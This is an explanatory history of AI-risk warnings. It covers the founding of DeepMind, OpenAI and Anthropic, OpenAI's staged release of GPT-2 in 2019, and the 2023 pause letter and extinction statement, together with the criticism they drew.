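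Musk recommended the book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, praised the book in a February 2015 blog post and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime.

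On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's own posts. A month later Altman proposed that safety be "a first-class requirement", and Musk answered, "Agree on all". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that evidence submitted ahead of the trial also showed the two men had agreed to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook would.

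Musk gave a different account when he testified in April 2026. He said AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds, Fortune (2026) reported. Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to a party in July 2015. If they are right, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan by then, though the quarrel may have strengthened his resolve. Rivlin (2025) writes in *AI Valley* that the race had always been personal for Musk, who also resented losing DeepMind to Google.

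OpenAI's stated mission helped it recruit people it might not have been able to attract with pay alone. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers in December 2015, Altman reported that the recruits were unmoved because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some stock, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. Fear of AI was only part of the attraction, since OpenAI also promised open research and benefits for everyone.

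OpenAI's founders also thought about their image. Musk wanted the announcement to mention a billion dollars because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. The announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's later account, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors together gave over $90 million.

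In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, emailed Musk about OpenAI's strategy. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. He said that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also reported that he and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite" for investing. Brockman seems to have believed in both the forecast, which attracted the money, and the concern for safety, which gave OpenAI its moral standing.

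### "Careful people should build it first"

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI both argued that careful people should build powerful AI first, because it was coming, somebody would build it whatever they did, and it could be catastrophic. This argument also assumes that the people building it are more careful than their rivals and will stay so under pressure, and that their joining the race will not add more danger than their care removes. Those who made the argument seldom spelled out these assumptions.

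The argument needs both the booster's forecast and the warner's fear. Without the forecast, there is no hurry, and a worried person could write papers or lobby for laws instead of building AI. There may still be good commercial reasons to build AI without the fear, but who builds it matters much less. The shared-assumption claim is therefore true of the people who used this argument, as they said themselves, but that does not mean the assumption was inflated. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved and AI would have proved a long-standing unproven theorem. Neither had happened by 2020, though AI did prove such theorems later.

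Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race depends on how its entry affects safety at every company, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a careless company would cause a disaster 30% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time. If a careful company enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if competition makes both companies take less care, adding ten percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk returns to 30% and the technology probably arrives sooner.

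Joining the field can also make it more likely that somebody will build AI anyway. Each new laboratory gives the others another competitor to worry about, much as each person in the queue outside Merton's bank gave others a reason to join it. In 2016 Musk told Brockman privately that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In 2017 OpenAI's public position was that it cooperated closely with DeepMind to avoid a race to deploy unsafe technology. In June 2026 Hassabis was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

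The argument that careful people should build AI sets no limit on the number of companies, because anyone who distrusts the existing ones can use it again. DeepMind's founders thought they were the careful people. Musk feared that Hassabis would end up controlling AGI, and helped start OpenAI. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared this fear of an "AGI dictatorship" but that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after failing to combine the laboratory with Tesla.

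Anthropic began in the same way. After Musk left, OpenAI needed money, so Altman set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and in 2019 took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who had joined in 2016 to work on safety and later led the development of the language model GPT-3, thought the deal was too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when they failed. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter controls. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for research on AI risk and had invested in DeepMind, led the first funding round of $124 million. In 2023 Anthropic accepted $2 billion from Google, the company Altman had started OpenAI to compete with.

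### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

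The next month, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, so what Altman had credited him with was, by his standards, a disaster. He puts much of the blame on Musk. He thinks AI researchers had begun to cooperate, until the launch of OpenAI turned attention to who would own the technology.

Altman's claim about DeepMind is well supported. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check, and he had an interest in presenting his company as a product of its fiercest critic's ideas. Warnings can lead people to build a technology even when those who gave them object, and those who feared AI most did not all approve of OpenAI. Within weeks of the launch, a correspondent wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger, and sent him a blog post making the case. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI could become less open as it came closer to building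 AI, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime.

### Whether the founders meant it

The lawsuit produced many internal messages, which could expose a sales motive. They show people who cared about publicity and were also frightened. Musk wanted the public to "root for us to succeed", but he also told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Altman's first email is harder to interpret. It was private, so it could not have been meant to impress customers, but he was writing to a billionaire whose fear of AI was well known and whose help he wanted. At the trial, Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had exploited his support for an altruistic project and "stole a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk founded a competing AI company, so he has his own interest in making that argument.

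The evidence is better for Amodei because it begins before he worked in the industry. In October 2013, as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he took part in a long strategy discussion with Yudkowsky and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites the discussion as proof that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, a point that became important in the arguments of September and October 2026.

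Amodei was one of the doubters present. Yudkowsky described an AI that covers the universe with smiling faces because it maximizes their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible, according to MIRI's summary (2014). In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Amodei doubts that an AI built from parts nobody understands would necessarily be dangerous. He took the subject seriously before he had anything to sell, but he was not yet giving his later warnings.

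He had come closer to them by July 2017, when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity, but he rejected the view that it was likely to. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. He also said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. He was working for an AI laboratory by then, but it was a nonprofit with little to sell. Someone trying to promote it with fear would hardly have stressed that things would probably turn out fine.

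Amodei's sincerity is little evidence that his colleagues were sincere. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that the AI labs form a coalition to prevent an arms race. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

### Would the laboratories have come anyway?

Perhaps the fear of extinction made little difference, because large companies were already turning to AI for commercial reasons. In late 2012 Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for the services of Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students, one of whom was Sutskever. The three had shown that a neural network could recognize everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The researchers stopped the auction at $44 million, with bids still rising, because they wanted to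 work for Google.

Google also had far more equipment. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that its main AI group had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. That year, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 and its successors are based. Even Amodei guessed in 2013 that Google would be the one to build a machine that sees as well as a person. These facts cast doubt on the idea that modern AI would not exist without Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

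People who warned about AI could have had more influence on when the companies started. Thiel thought investing in AGI was contrarian in 2010 and mainstream by late 2012, so Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to him during the short period when that introduction was probably hardest to replace. It may have brought DeepMind forward by a year or two. OpenAI is better evidence that warnings lead people to build AI, because its founders gave the danger as their reason, its main donor feared AI, and some of its staff turned down much higher pay. Anthropic depended on OpenAI for its founders and on donors worried about AI for its first money.

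Safety researchers also contributed technology. In the 2017 interview, Amodei described a method his team had developed with DeepMind for training machines to pursue goals too complicated to write down. A person watches two short clips of a machine's behavior and picks the better one. A second neural network learns from many such choices to predict what the person will prefer, and the machine is trained to behave in the ways the network predicts. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions. Amodei had told Wiblin that his safety work might speed up progress, but he expected the effect to be minor. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

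Without the warnings, Google would probably still have built powerful language models, but it might have waited longer to release them. Some people who worry about AI think that would have been worse, because the leading laboratories might have had nobody working on safety. In 2017, three or four of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff worked on it.

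## GPT-2: the model OpenAI held back in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that this was the first known time a major research organization had cited safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. OpenAI published the full model that November, after nine months without a disaster, and the episode became the standard example of an AI company raising a false alarm.

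### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a story about a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz who had found them.

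OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a small version, 8% of the full size, and withheld the larger ones along with the training data and training code. It called this an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. The announcement did not mention extinction or loss of control, so it was not a catastrophic-risk warning. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario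 Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which held back a model of its own in 2026.

### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase "too dangerous" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The *Independent*'s *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgment to OpenAI in its first sentence, but its second reported only that OpenAI was worried about misuse. *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good* (Bailey) repeated a TechCrunch headline that called the model "considered too dangerous to release". The BBC's headline, *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019), applied "malicious" to the program, although OpenAI had used the word for what people might do with it. Knight (2019) had a milder headline, *An AI that Writes Convincing Prose Risks Mass-Producing Fake News*.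 In November, The Verge's headline still described GPT-2 as the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share".

OpenAI helped create the impression that GPT-2 was dangerous. It emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all wait until February 14 to publish, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and many readers thought OpenAI had found this particular model to be dangerous. OpenAI later said it had only been unable to rule that out. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, whether or not it meant to, and also blamed the journalists.

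The headlines had some basis, since anyone who withholds a model on safety grounds must think that releasing it is too risky for the moment. But they left out OpenAI's doubts and the fact that this judgment was only for the moment.

### The objections, and OpenAI's answer

Most academic language researchers were unimpressed. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organization fast.ai, summarized their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Howard himself worried that such programs could flood the web with plausible prose.

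Other critics objected to the secrecy. AI researchers normally publish their models so that others can check and build on them. Matt Gardner, who worked on language models, complained that journalists had seen the large version while no researcher he knew of had. Lawfare reported that some people suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI".

The evidence of danger also looked weak. One researcher joked that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) questioned whether OpenAI had presented the model's abilities fairly, but noted that the company had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each featured sample took. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter, asked the company to release the full model. It compared the model to Photoshop, which it said had done little harm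 because everyone knew that pictures could be faked. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Any laboratory that withholds a model will struggle to escape the accusation that it is seeking publicity. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, that a laboratory has to say what is new and powerful about a model to justify holding it back, just as it would to claim credit for a breakthrough. OpenAI's announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. However, OpenAI had no plan to sell GPT-2 and was still a nonprofit. The for-profit company and Microsoft's investment came later that year, but nobody has shown that the warning had anything to do with either.

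OpenAI's main answer was that it wanted to establish a habit of caution before models became more dangerous. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered using GPT-2 on a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good it had become. Cameron said withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", because if researchers did not change their habits while doing so would "seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter.

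Cameron also recalled a Google blog post from January 2019 that listed writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar system. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish without fuss, and thought they should act first and "frame this". By this account, OpenAI did want to control the story, but mainly to get people talking about risk. Cameron was speaking after the event and had a reputation to protect, but a publicist would not have volunteered the remarks about symbolism and framing.

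### Testing the warning

In May OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages and watch what happened after each release. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. An early test used stories that people had picked as the best samples. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

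A propagandist who wanted thousands of articles could not select them by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. They took the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had each of three versions of GPT-2 write 300 continuations. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

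| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference in scores between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the last one. Some readers noticed contradictions, and one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars, but none said they suspected a machine. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reported that readers often spotted errors and believed the story anyway. The study tested the versions one after another on a single news topic, so small differences in the scores mean little. It also measured whether people believed the text, which is only part of what makes propaganda work.

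Researchers at a center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested a more specific danger. They gave four copies of GPT-2 further training, each on a different collection of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist or anarchist. They then had each model complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is" about 50 times. Each model quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and software that sorted the outputs by topic largely separated the four ideologies. Some outputs strayed from the ideology, such as one from the white supremacist model that called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The experiment showed that extremists could make such a tool, but not that they wanted one or that it would win them recruits.

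Machine-written text also turned out to be difficult to detect. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from a machine, a detector with 95% accuracy on both human and machine text would catch 95 of them but wrongly flag 495 posts by people. OpenAI thought a usable detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI's staff watched online forums where people organized disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, the warning publicized the misuse it was meant to prevent, though apparently only among people who could not carry it out. Governments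 and skilled criminals would have been much harder to observe.

### The copies

Holding back a model only works if nobody else publishes an equivalent. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a similar model they had built in about two months specifically to write fake news. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that secrecy was the greater danger, because defenders needed strong models to study. The team did not publish the largest version at first, but when researchers emailed to ask for it, Zellers looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them.

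In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and planned to release his copy. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. Part of the appeal was that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into "something magical, something scary". This supports the claim that the warning drew attention to GPT-2, although in this case the attention came from someone copying the model rather than a customer.

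Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained to Leahy how the model could be misused, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. A researcher at MIRI then told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that future laboratories would need to feel free to take their time with a dangerous system. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his model, which was much weaker than OpenAI's.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it went on ten trial versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000. He said Google had provided the computing because it wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train large models. In September the software company Salesforce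 published a slightly larger model, and Grover's creators released their largest version.

Two other companies that worked on language, Hugging Face and AI21, followed OpenAI's lead and held back their largest models, though AI21 said the risk of fake news was exaggerated. Shevlane estimated that the staged release delayed public access to a model as good as GPT-2 by four to seven months. OpenAI stated in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its original plan and had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Cameron admitted that the existence of the copies had contributed to the decision.

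### Was the warning justified?

In February 2019 OpenAI knew that GPT-2 could write convincing short fakes, but it had no example of anyone misusing it. OpenAI could publish the model later if the fear proved groundless, but it could not take back copies people had already downloaded. Delaying release by some months was also a modest precaution, so it required less evidence than halting research would have. The delay kept outside researchers from studying the model, a problem OpenAI could have reduced by giving them access before it briefed journalists.

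The warning was too pessimistic about GPT-2 itself. The full model was public from November 2019, and no serious harm from it came to light. But OpenAI also wrote that month that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as they became more reliable, and this happened. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a later open model on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and let it post there without telling the other users. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models, though none had gained a significant audience by doing so. OpenAI was right about how people would use such programs, but on this evidence it overestimated how much the fakes would achieve.

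The 2019 announcement also listed benefits, including writing assistants and more capable chatbots, and those arrived too. OpenAI's hopes and fears both came from the belief that language models would keep improving as they grew, and that belief was correct.

OpenAI wanted to change how researchers publish, with mixed results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a new model, so that auditors could report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommended staged release in 2023, but it also describes how the approach can fail. Someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its first limited release. OpenAI never published GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and charged customers for access to it. From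 then on, caution and profit both gave the company a reason to keep its models closed, which made the complaint about closed science more convincing than in 2019.

GPT-2 became the standard example of crying wolf because the short version of the story is damning: a company said its AI was too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headline writers. Unlike the boy in the fable, who knew there was no wolf, OpenAI said it was unsure, ran tests and changed its policy as the results came in. The example is a fair criticism of how OpenAI handled the press, but it is poor evidence against warnings of extinction, because OpenAI gave no such warning about GPT-2.

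Defenders of the decision often say that OpenAI was early rather than wrong. Anyone could say the same of any failed warning, since the danger could still appear later. The argument is somewhat persuasive here because OpenAI named the misuses in advance and people later committed them with more capable models of the same kind.

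## The open letters of 2023

By 2023, ChatGPT had made language models famous, and thousands of people signed two public warnings that went much further than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 four years earlier. The first, in March, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models. The second, in May, was signed by the heads of the leading companies and did not ask AI companies to do anything specific.

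### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose it. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for a regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-made material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

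The letter gave some familiar reasons and some extreme ones. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilization. It said "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and it promised a long and prosperous "AI summer" if people managed the technology well.

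A footnote supported the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" by citing OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. This warning relied on the sellers' account of their product, so it was criti-hype if that account was inflated.

The institute answered the charge in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It knew of no natural barrier to AGI and expected it to arrive sooner than many people had thought, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Its staff had written the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Within days more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters added false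 signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The institute had financial ties to people who built AI. Musk's foundation gave it about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Fortune (2023) named Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, as one of the institute's founders. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, objected that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI, which had the best model, while companies that employed some of the signers caught up. When discussing foreign rivals, the institute had argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If so, it was also little time to write and test safety rules for a whole industry.

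### Twenty-two words

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be the same kind of global priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no date or probability, did not explain how the disaster would happen, and made no demand on any company.

The statement was deliberately brief. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", and that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat was or how to stop it. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said the organizers hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming absurd. The statement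 was therefore performative by design, since it was meant to change what others thought respectable.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, though none of them had signed the March letter. Senior people at Microsoft and Google also signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not, and said that people must deal with the harm AI was already doing.

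Many signers had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. The list also included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former United Nations disarmament official and several professors in China. Their signatures make it hard to explain the whole statement as marketing. But McKibben's independence did not make him an expert on AI, and a long list of names can make a warning look better supported than it is. The most informative signers were those who, like Hinton, knew the technology and had given something up to speak, whereas executives gave up nothing by signing a sentence that made no demands.

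### What the signers' companies did next

No leading company announced a pause. Musk, who signed the March letter, registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada that same month and introduced it to the public in July. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed both documents. His company released a language model in April, but it was much weaker than GPT-4, so the release did not break the letter's terms.

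Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Anthropic released a new model in July, and in September it announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

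Critics took this as proof of insincerity. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that leaders who believed the statement should shut down their data centers. The objection is strong against Musk, who asked others to stop while he prepared to start his own AI work. It is weaker against executives who thought that careful people should build AI first, because they would have signed the statement and kept building even if they were sincere. Their conduct therefore does not show whether they feared extinction, only that any such fear did not lead them to accept a substantial limit on their own work.

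### The critics' replies

The March letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that described language models as systems that string words together without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also objected to the letter's talk of imagined "powerful digital minds". They argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that harm came from the people and corporations deploying automated systems, and that regulators should demand transparency and stop the exploitation of workers.

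In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training. An inspector could check that, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Mitchell said the letter's assumptions benefited the institute's supporters, but she had a commercial connection of her own through her employer, Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models.

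Three days after the second statement, *The Atlantic* published Matteo Wong's essay *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (2023), which also ran under the title "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The essay brought most of the criticisms together. Bender told Wong that the warning "makes the product seem more powerful". Wong compared the warning to an advertisement, because readers who believed it would feel foolish not to invest. He thought it also protected the companies from blame, since they could say they had begged for regulation. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said it distracted people from problems they could start fixing at once, such as facial recognition that makes more mistakes with some races. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said the companies would hollow out any new agency they helped to design.

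Wong cited some evidence of how executives had acted. Days after telling the Senate that government intervention would be critical, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI law was too strict. He withdrew the threat after a backlash. Wong also pointed to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, who had both asked Congress for regulation. These cases show that it is easy to ask for rules in general, and that a company's response to a particular rule is better evidence of what it wants. They do not show that the warning brought anyone more investment, and Wong offered no figures on this.

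Wong accepted that some signers were in earnest, and he reported Bengio's view that AI could trigger a catastrophe, whether by itself or in human hands. But he called the apocalypse science fiction and relied on Whittaker's judgment that newer models had more data and parameters but worked in fundamentally the same way. That judgment has held up poorly, and two years later, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) found the industry's pessimists "harder to dismiss". He noted that progress had seemed to speed up in late 2024, with models that reason at length and agents that act on a computer, and that there was now more evidence of danger to discuss. His first essay could still be right about what the companies gained from the statement.

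Some academic critics went further and denied that superhuman AI was possible. They used a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that honest public argument must be true, sincere and acceptable by shared norms. They said the extinction argument was false because intelligence belongs to living people who share a society and cannot come from computation alone. Like the sociologists of expectations, they thought that such talk still influences what people build and fund. They were more cautious about sincerity, admitting that they could not know what the speakers believed. They also granted that humans could destroy themselves by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, so by their account a machine can be dangerous without being intelligent in their sense.

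### *Nature* and the "low bar"

In late June, an editorial in *Nature* made the distraction, investment and authority claims together. In its headline, the journal told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. The editors called such talk "a magician's sleight of hand" that drew attention from real problems, and said the idea of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulating the industry.

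Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly. In a later, fuller version, *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Hospitals treat many healthy people for suspected heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Courts do the reverse, and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

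Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price then turned to airlines, which have about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He thought AI that threatened the whole species should be at least that safe. The editors would therefore have needed near certainty to set the danger aside, and he doubted that they had the expertise to claim it.

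He set the bar so low because a 1 in 10 million chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 800 deaths on average. Someone who is 99% sure that superhuman AI is impossible still accepts a 1% chance that it is possible, and must then ask how dangerous it would be.

One objection is that this reasoning can justify anything, because a person can always describe a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability matter. Price accepted this in general, but replied that AI researchers' estimates of the probability of disaster were far from tiny. The critics doubted those estimates, and some of the researchers worked for the companies. Price advised decision-makers to ignore attacks on experts' motives unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. A large shareholding plainly can affect it. Price also had an interest, because he had co-founded a Cambridge research center on existential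 risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees.

Price showed that the editors were wrong to treat the danger as unfit for serious discussion, but not that they were wrong about the effects of discussing it. His rule also does not specify how much money or attention to take from other problems. He wanted people to work on both kinds of risk together. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, took a similar view and argued that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent the extreme ones. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether fear of catastrophe makes people care less about present harm.

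### What the news coverage contained

Several critics blamed journalists for spreading the warnings. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied Vinsel's term to the March letter and said that Western media had often repeated the letter's claims uncritically. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, described a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" in which companies and commentators use frightening stories to win an audience. Studies of news coverage can test some of these claims, though most compare coverage before and after ChatGPT rather than before and after the letters.

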